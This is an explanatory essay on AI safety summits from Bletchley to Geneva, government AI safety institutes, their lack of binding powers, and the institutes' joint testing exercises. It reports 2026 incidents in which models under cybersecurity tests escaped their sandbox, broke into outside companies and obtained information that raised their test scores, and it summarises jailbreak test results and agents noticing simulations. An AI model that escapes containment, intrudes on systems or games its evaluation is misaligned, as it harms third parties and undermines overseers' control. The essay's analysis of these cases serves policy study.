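# AI Safety Summits and Government AI Safety Institutes: Can They Gain Binding Authority?

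## What binding authority means and how a forum could acquire it

An AI safety summit is an international meeting at which governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, usually with the companies that build it. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and drew 28 countries and the European Union. In the same month, the United Kingdom and the United States announced national AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI models and study their risks. Other countries have since founded institutes, some with "security" or "standards" in their names. The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

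Most of these bodies can discuss, test and advise, but cannot make a company do anything. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the think tank IAPS lists "No regulatory powers" among the features the British, American and Japanese institutes share.

### Authority and influence

Binding authority is a legal power to require something of a company or a state, with consequences for refusal. Influence without that power can secure the same cooperation, but only while the company or state is willing. Before the American developer Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, to attack the model's safeguards and look for weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A few months later the company decided not to submit a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to the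 institute before release, and the institute had no power to require it. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, calls the decision a first for a major model.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Summits normally produce political declarations, which are voluntary commitments that several governments make together.

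### The five powers

Whether a body has binding authority over AI developers comes down to five powers:

1. It can demand information, such as test results or reports of accidents.
2. It can test a model without the developer's consent.
3. It can set mandatory standards.
4. It can stop a model, before release or afterwards.
5. It can punish refusal.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds the equivalent of all five over aircraft makers. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight. The agency grounded aircraft of that type, as the magazine FLYING reports, and capped Boeing's output of the 737 Max at 38 a month. The FAA (2025) found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory and a supplier's, and found that Boeing had sought airworthiness certificates for two unairworthy aircraft. It proposed fines of $3,139,319, the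 most the statute allowed. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*.

$3.1 million is a trifle for a company of Boeing's size. The power to stop production matters more because it directly affects revenue, and the agency raised the cap to 42 a month only after its inspectors had reviewed the manufacturing lines. But Fortune (2025) notes that Boeing's output in 2024 fell well below the cap anyway, so a formal power can have less effect on what a company does than it appears to.

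The same gap matters for AI, where time is short. Suppose that a week before a frontier model's release, a government tester finds that the model gives serious help with a cyberattack, and the developer intends to release it anyway. The tester can warn the developer and a minister, but whether anyone can do more, and how soon, depends on the country's law. A fine imposed a year later may deter the next developer, but it leaves this model on the market. Where testing requires the developer's consent, the tester may never have seen the model.

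### Where legal power comes from

Binding authority usually comes from a national statute. A legislature names a body, lists what it may require and of whom, and sets the penalties. The body has only those powers, which is why the FAA could not fine Boeing more than its statute allowed.

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding in international law on the states that consent to it. Signing at a conference is often not enough. For example, an international agreement enters into force for the United States only once the president has ratified it or otherwise formally consented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. Treaties also apply to companies mostly indirectly. Some treaty provisions bind the United States towards other countries, but American courts cannot enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's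 *International Law and Agreements*. A state would normally also have to pass a statute to give an inspector the right to enter a developer's premises.

Governments can also use an existing power for a new purpose. The clearest case so far is in the United States. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that ten days later, the government stopped the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same week that it became public.

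The US government used export control law, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. On June 12 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without public rulemaking. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

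So an agency with no AI statute stopped a frontier model in an evening. It is much less clear whether it had the legal authority to do so. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner. A person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain". It adds that one provision in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals. The department can respond that outsiders can train a rival model on the original's answers, a practice called distillation, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Rozenshtein thinks the authority plausible, but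 points out that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. Opponents of the order filed a lawsuit on June 23.

Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules. That criticism is hard to dismiss even if the order was wise. Export control let the government stop a model and punish refusal, but it set no safety standard that the next developer could read and meet. The stop was also total only by accident, because a company able to check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

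### Why a summit declaration creates no powers

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions on agreements that lack legal force. Its drafting committee defines them as written agreements between states or international organizations that do not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, calls this absence of rights or obligations the key element of the definition because it separates such agreements from treaties. The participants' intention decides whether an agreement is binding. Under the draft text that Santalova reproduces in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, an agreement is not binding if the participants do not intend to bind themselves legally.

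Governments choose their words carefully to signal whether they intend a text to be legally binding. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) gives its officials a table of substitutions in *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*. The table replaces "shall" with "will", "agree" with "jointly decide", and "enter into force" with "come into effect". The United States likewise told the commission that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for texts with legal force.

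By that measure, the declaration from the first summit is not binding. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains neither "shall" nor "agree", and instead uses "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". In the passage most relevant to testing, the governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Governments also "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a companion statement from a session that company leaders also attended.

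The rank of the people who sign an agreement does not determine whether it is binding. In 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe. According to *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, they included a statement that the text was not eligible for registration under the article of the UN Charter that covers treaties.

Declarations still have value. The Congressional Research Service credits such instruments with "significant moral and political incentives for compliance", and members of the commission noted that they can guide the reading of a treaty or prepare the way for one. They are also quick. An American president can join one without a vote in Congress, which largely explains why governments like them. But a declaration gives nobody a right to inspect a company. Writing "shall" throughout a summit text would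 not by itself create that right, because the text would still bind only states, and each state would have to give some agency the power to act.

### Four routes from discussion to force

The most direct route is for a parliament to give an institute powers. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a stronger AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. An act of parliament would then fix the institute's existence and duties, so a minister alone could not abolish or redirect it. The institute would still have no power over companies unless the act granted it. IAPS describes the institutes' relationship with industry as productively close, though risky for their impartiality. Developers may share less with an institute that has the power to inspect them.

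States could instead conclude a treaty, which would bind each state that joined and could set up a permanent secretariat to prepare meetings and follow up on decisions. But negotiation takes years, and a treaty does not bind states that stay out. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI because the leading developers are based in very few countries, and a treaty without those countries would leave out the developers it is meant to govern.

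A national legislature or regulator can also turn a forum's test methods or thresholds into legal duties, while the forum itself stays advisory. World Trade Organization rules, for instance, rely on food standards that a separate advisory body writes. This route suits the institutes as they are, since they already write and refine tests. IAPS found that in the EU such work feeds into a wider regulatory process, whereas the Japanese and American institutes kept to light-touch procedures. To be adopted this way, a standard must be precise enough for a company to know whether it has complied, and the summits have produced few standards that precise.

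Finally, a government can ban the sale of a model in its territory unless the developer meets certain requirements. The EU's AI Act does this and enforces its requirements with fines. A government with a large market can thus bind foreign developers without their own governments' consent. However, a developer can decline to sell there, and the requirements may not cover a model that the developer only tests or uses in-house.

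### The incidents of 2026 and a timeline

That limit stopped being theoretical between July and September 2026, when developers disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' computer systems. On July 21 OpenAI said that its models had exploited an unknown flaw during a cybersecurity test to reach the open internet. They had then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained information that raised their test score (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins at three organizations. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August Meta disclosed a similar case involving the same testing contractor (Cyprus Mail,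 *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test*, 2026). Anthropic had at first judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after finding a fourth case, it revised that view and said that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

No law required OpenAI to disclose any of this. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only when more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Booth. There was also no rule on how a company must contain a model during testing. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this gap with the strict regulation of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Within days, two members of Congress responded with a bipartisan bill, as AFP reported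 in *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026). In Britain, members of the House of Lords proposed a "last resort" power to shut down AI systems and data centres. According to Mondaq (2026), the government rejected it, saying the country cannot "simply turn AI off".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park; the UK and the US announce AI safety institutes |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul |
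| February 2025 | Third summit, in Paris |
| February 2026 | Fourth summit, in New Delhi |
| June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary vetting scheme; ten days later the Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by models under test |
| August 2026 | Meta discloses a similar case; the EU's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their makers take effect |
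| September 2026 | Anthropic reports a fourth incident; a UK parliamentary committee calls for a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute |
| December 2026 | Neither the US Congress nor the UK Parliament has passed a law that gives its national institute binding powers |

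## The summit series from Bletchley to Geneva

The four AI summits since 2023 share no charter, no permanent secretariat and no voting rule. The host government chooses the agenda and guest list and leads negotiations on the non-binding declaration that participants release.

In January 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo on how the series works and how governments could improve it. The memo describes the series as a forum for dialogue and consensus that lacks the decision-making authority of a formal institution. Some of its authors have inside knowledge of the series, including Henry de Zoete, a main author, who led the British government's preparations for Bletchley. Their involvement is a reason to trust the memo on procedure, but to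 be more careful with its verdict that the first two summits were successful.

Governments usually create an institution before they start a series of conferences. For example, they concluded a climate treaty, which created the secretariat that organizes the annual climate conferences. The AI series started with a conference instead. This made it quick to set up, but no government has a duty to host the next summit, attend it, or report on what it promised at the last one.

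### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain gave the first summit a narrow subject, and the Bletchley Declaration is mostly about frontier models. In it, the governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and models that do not follow human intent, according to the text the UK Government published. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in each country, which they accepted might differ. The United States and China endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

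On the second day the hosts gathered a smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with executives from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The group did not include China. It agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after release. According to the UK Government's record in the chair's statement, governments also planned to share the results with other countries where the model would be available, if they could do so safely.

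That last point matters more to most countries than the rest of the summit, because the frontier models they use come from foreign companies. But a country without its own developer gained no right to the test results and depends on the goodwill of whichever government has them.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and kept the two levels of participation. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met by video and signed the Seoul Declaration. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. Mexico and New Zealand were new to the ministers' list. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but were not on the list in Seoul.

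The ministers were more specific about danger than the leaders at Bletchley had been. They recognized that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the closest the summit governments came to a common standard that a regulator could later have adopted.

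The summits' subject also began to widen in Seoul. Leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own chapter in their statement. The innovation chapter covers energy use and small companies' access to AI resources, and the inclusivity chapter covers education and the gap between rich and poor countries. In an annex, the leaders set out their ambition for an international network of AI safety institutes.

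### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The Seoul summit's best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to on the opening day. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presented them as a world first. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed, although no Chinese minister signed the governments' statement. More organizations had joined by February 7, 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

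Each company promised that by the French summit in February 2025 it would publish a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA keeps in its archive of AI laws and policies, sets out what the framework must contain.

For cyberattacks, for example, the company first decides how much help with an attack would be intolerable and explains how it set that threshold. It assesses the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards until the remaining risk falls below it. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It must also give staff clear responsibility for meeting the commitments, report publicly on how it carries them out, and explain what part outsiders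 play.

That is a serious promise. It even covers models that a company trains but never sells, which a rule about market access may miss. But the company itself sets the threshold, judges whether the model has reached it, and decides whether the safeguards are enough. Home governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company can change its approach if it publicly explains why. It can also withhold details from the public if they would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should still share more with its home government.

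Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, but it is much harder to check whether the framework is any good. One company could set its cyberattack threshold at a level next year's model is likely to reach, while another could set its own too high for any foreseeable model, and both would have published a threshold. The commitments require thresholds precise enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed them, so a vague framework does not comply. However, they appoint nobody to make that assessment, and they attach no consequence to missing the deadline, publishing a weak framework, or releasing a model above the company's own threshold. A company that did any of these would risk only criticism from the press and perhaps from its customers.

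In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute. This probably broke no promise made in Seoul, because the commitments are loosely worded. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", by evaluators such as independent testers and their home government, which for Anthropic is the American one. But the decision did deny a government tester the kind of access that leaders and companies had endorsed at Bletchley.

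It is also hard to tell how much the commitments changed company behavior. OpenAI had adopted its own framework the year before, and the British announcement asked companies to publish one only "where they have not done so already". Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies, but do not measure the effect. Their other example, which is easier to verify, is that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the Seoul commitments, so part of a voluntary text entered a regulator's process.

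Several supporters expected this from the start. In the British announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, hoped they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That would be useful, but someone outside the companies would have to make the comparison, and the summit series has no staff for it.

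### Paris, February 2025

France called its event the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger. It invited about 90 countries and added science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. Safety stayed on the programme as part of "Trust", one of several tracks. Velasco and colleagues had warned that topics such as the future of work and culture could pull the series into much broader disputes about technology companies.

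The final statement reflects the new programme. In its opening, participants said they wanted to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides, in line with the UN's development goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). As at earlier summits, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the priorities include innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, and environmental sustainability. The word "safe" appears in the priorities as one of seven adjectives in a list. The priorities do not include the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before Paris.

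ThePrint counts 58 countries among the signatories, along with the EU and the African Union, while HRD counts 64 signatories, including China. The United Kingdom, which founded the series, and the United States, which has the most leading developers, refused to sign. On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft as vague and without firm commitments. It also cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

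Refusing had no legal consequence for either country. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a later and separate initiative.)

### New Delhi, February 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. Eighty-nine countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras": skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, AI in science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. In its opening, participants said that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (New Kerala, 2026).

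The New Delhi declaration's principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes a framework that combines international cooperation with respect for national sovereignty and treats AI as a key driver of growth.

The American and Chinese delegations each promoted their own approach at the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told countries that they could be sovereign in AI by owning and using the best technology, with the United States as their partner. He offered technical assistance and a programme to integrate their companies with American AI products. Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice minister, argued for multilateral governance and open-source models, and drew attention to China's AI conference in Shanghai, according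 to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

The number of countries endorsing the main text roughly tripled in a little over two years. The broader subject helps to explain the increase. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer, and their pressing questions are whether they can afford AI, run it and train people to use it. A summit only about catastrophic misuse would have offered them little.

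The change still matters for binding authority because, to restrain a frontier model, the few governments with legal control over its developers would have to agree on which dangers justify stopping it. Ministers in Seoul had started on that question, but none of the seven pillars in New Delhi is devoted to it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit and has continued through every change of host. Chaired by Bengio, it summarizes the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can make it safer. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

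More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The UN, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 29 countries each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments can therefore comment on a finding they dislike but cannot remove it. Much of the report's value comes from this independence, since the host shapes the rest of each summit.

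In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". A regulator could do more with the International AI Safety Report, for example by using it to decide which capabilities a mandatory test should cover. The report is limited as a basis for regulation because its writers have no right to see a company's unpublished test results and because a yearly edition ages quickly. Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions significant technical progress and heavy investment in AI agents in the year between the two full editions.

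### What the Oxford Martin group proposes

Velasco and colleagues want to keep the annual summit and build a modest organization around it. Their main recommendation is to split participation into two tracks, so that a summit can discuss economic opportunity with everyone and still cover its original subject.

Track 1 would deal only with the governance of the most advanced AI. It would bring together countries that have strong AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, a concentration of experts or relevant regulation. The memo suggests the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover the use of AI in the public interest.

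| Element | Practice so far | Proposal of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a host | Ad hoc | Regions take turns; Track 1 countries in the region bid, two years ahead |
| Secretariat | The host's own staff | A small core team that stays from summit to summit, plus staff from the host |
| Guest list | The host decides | Agreed criteria for Track 1; wider invitations for Track 2 |
| Agenda | The host decides | A Track 1 committee keeps a plan for several years; past, current and next hosts coordinate |
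| Meetings | Six months apart at first, sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva | One summit a year, with a technical and ministerial meeting in between |

The interim meetings would review new science and check progress on earlier promises. The group also recommends regular contact with the UN and the network of institutes.

Eighteen months later, little of this had happened. In the July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcome growing participation and the early announcement of hosts through 2028. But they find that the series still relies on informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, which limits its long-term effect on policy. They repeat the call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, so that a growing public event does not displace sustained work on frontier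 AI.

These reforms would add none of the five powers. A secretariat could ask companies and governments what they had done about their promises and publish the names of those that did not reply. This would make it easier to judge the Seoul commitments, but nobody would be required to answer. Track 1 governments could finally agree on risk thresholds, and their technical meetings could make the thresholds precise enough for a law, but they would become mandatory only once a legislature or regulator adopted them. The memo would not let anyone test a model without consent, stop it or punish a refusal. Even losing a seat in Track 1 would not be a sanction, because the suggested criteria cover a country's capabilities and regulation but not whether it kept its commitments.

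Track 1 would add a regular meeting of most of the governments that could use such powers at home. The series has lacked this since Seoul, and arguably since Bletchley, where China joined the general declaration but not the agreement on testing.

### Whether to formalize the series

The best argument for keeping the summits informal is that informality got leaders to attend. A head of government who can shape a summit has a reason to spend time and prestige on it, and that attention helps negotiators get promises from companies. Velasco and colleagues accept this, and also that fixed rules could deter countries and that a permanent secretariat takes money and long negotiations. Its location could also be divisive. The OECD would be an obvious host, but China is not a member.

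But a summit series that starts afresh with each host loses knowledge. Records are uneven, staff disperse, and later hosts may know less about advanced AI than the British team did. The Seoul plan for thresholds, for example, had a deadline, but no permanent staff were responsible for preparing the proposals or putting them on the agenda in Paris. The host had other priorities, and nobody was in a position to insist that the proposals be discussed.

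A secretariat would not have solved the larger problem in Paris, however, which was that the United States disagreed with the text and with the emphasis on safety. Velasco and colleagues themselves consider sustained political will more important than any design. A small permanent team therefore looks worthwhile mainly because it is cheap and would require governments to give up almost nothing. Track 1 is more ambitious and more fragile, since it would need the United States and China to agree on an agenda about the risks of their own companies' products.

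### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the fifth summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither refers specifically to frontier models, although the Swiss say they have left the framework open enough to respond to new developments.

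Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the Geneva summit. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Preparatory events are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that an early consultation drew 55 written submissions.

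Some Swiss statements come close to the Oxford Martin proposals. Federal Council member Albert Rosti said that Switzerland wants to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. If that cooperation includes the agenda, it would be a first step towards the coordination between hosts that the memo recommends.

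Ambassador Thomas Schneider, who led the negotiation of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, told the New Delhi summit that Switzerland would be a facilitator. The Swiss do not plan to create an authority. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) argues that AI is too broad for any single institution or instrument to govern. He compares AI with engines, which societies have governed for 200 years through thousands of technical, legal and social norms.

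The comparison is a fair argument against one world regulator for every use of AI. But Schneider also observes that countries have harmonized their rules for aircraft more than their rules for cars, which people mostly use locally. Frontier models are closer to aircraft, since a developer can offer one in many countries on the day of its release. His comparison therefore supports common rules for frontier models, though these need to be written in less than 200 years.

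## The international network of AI safety institutes

Common rules for frontier models would need common tests, and governments gave that work to a separate network of their technical institutes. The network's founding document is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration of May 2024. Its commitments are voluntary and cautious. Governments stated a "shared intent" to make their testing methods more compatible, and said they "may" share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

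Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were potential members, but that September the US government instead named Kenya as the final founding member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

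The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes them as "technical organisations". Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) reports that the meeting brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The network itself appears to have no budget or secretariat. The United States led it for the first year, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator in December 2025.

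### The change of name

By mid-2025 Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had also dropped "safety" from its own. Some members blocked a proposal to rename the network when it met in Vancouver that July, the head of the South Korean institute said in an interview (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Later that year, members meeting in San Diego agreed on a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

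The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change of name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex used a blunter headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

The new name describes the members' work but not its purpose, which probably made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST, the US standards agency, still publicizes the group's work, for example in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A group devoted to measurement is less likely to ask for powers over companies. But a law that requires testing has to specify how to test, and the network could supply the methods.

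### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises, the last of them in two strands.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October and November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a benchmark in 14 languages |
| Languages, June 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks in ten languages |
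| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | UK, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public benchmarks |

The American institute is not among the named participants after the pilot, although the cybersecurity testers used software that it had written.

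The pilot mainly tested the institutes' own testing methods. All three institutes gave the model school mathematics problems with eight worked examples, yet their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. They compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

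The institutes got different scores on reading comprehension because they chose different methods. The American institute wrote detailed instructions, told the model to reason step by step, and measured 82.7. With basic instructions, Singapore's institute measured 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. Each result is valid, since a tester may want to know what a model can do with expert prompting or how it handles an ordinary request. But if a law had set a limit of 80 on this scale, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

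*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The models were worst at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

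The exercise also tested whether another AI model could replace the human reviewers. The model's judgments differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese responses. Across languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. Differences in national law also caused problems. The Canadian reviewers considered one copyright prompt invalid in Canada because it involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright there since 2016.

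The third exercise moved on to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other in tests on fraud and data leaks. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a US social security application while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. In the break-ins of 2026, by contrast, models mistook real systems for part of a test.

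In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. Most had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. On the harder benchmark, one model ran out of its text allowance on 81% of the tasks it failed, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. Chance also had a large effect on results. On the easier benchmark, the other model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but failed them in others. Repeating each task five times reduced the uncertainty, and ten attempts reduced it only slightly more. A legal testing standard would need to specify details such as the number of attempts.

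The exercises are weak evidence about today's frontier models because the named models all date from 2024. Some members have since worked in pairs. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak data, according to SG AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. South Korea's institute also signed a cooperation agreement with Canada's, as Khan (2026) reports in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*.

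### What members can share

Anyone can download the models that the network has named, so the institutes needed no developer's permission to test them. Testing unreleased models does require permission, and the British and American institutes are the best placed to see them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes rules for what these two institutes should pass on. For each kind of information, she asks whether sharing it would build trust, capacity or consensus, whether it contains company secrets, and whether a leak could advance a rival's research or threaten national security.

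| Rule | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, test results once a model is public |
| Withhold from the network, perhaps share with one trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

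Company confidentiality matters so much because developers grant access voluntarily and can stop cooperating if they see their secrets circulating among ten governments. National security is a separate concern because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a foreign rival could use stolen weights or research to catch up.

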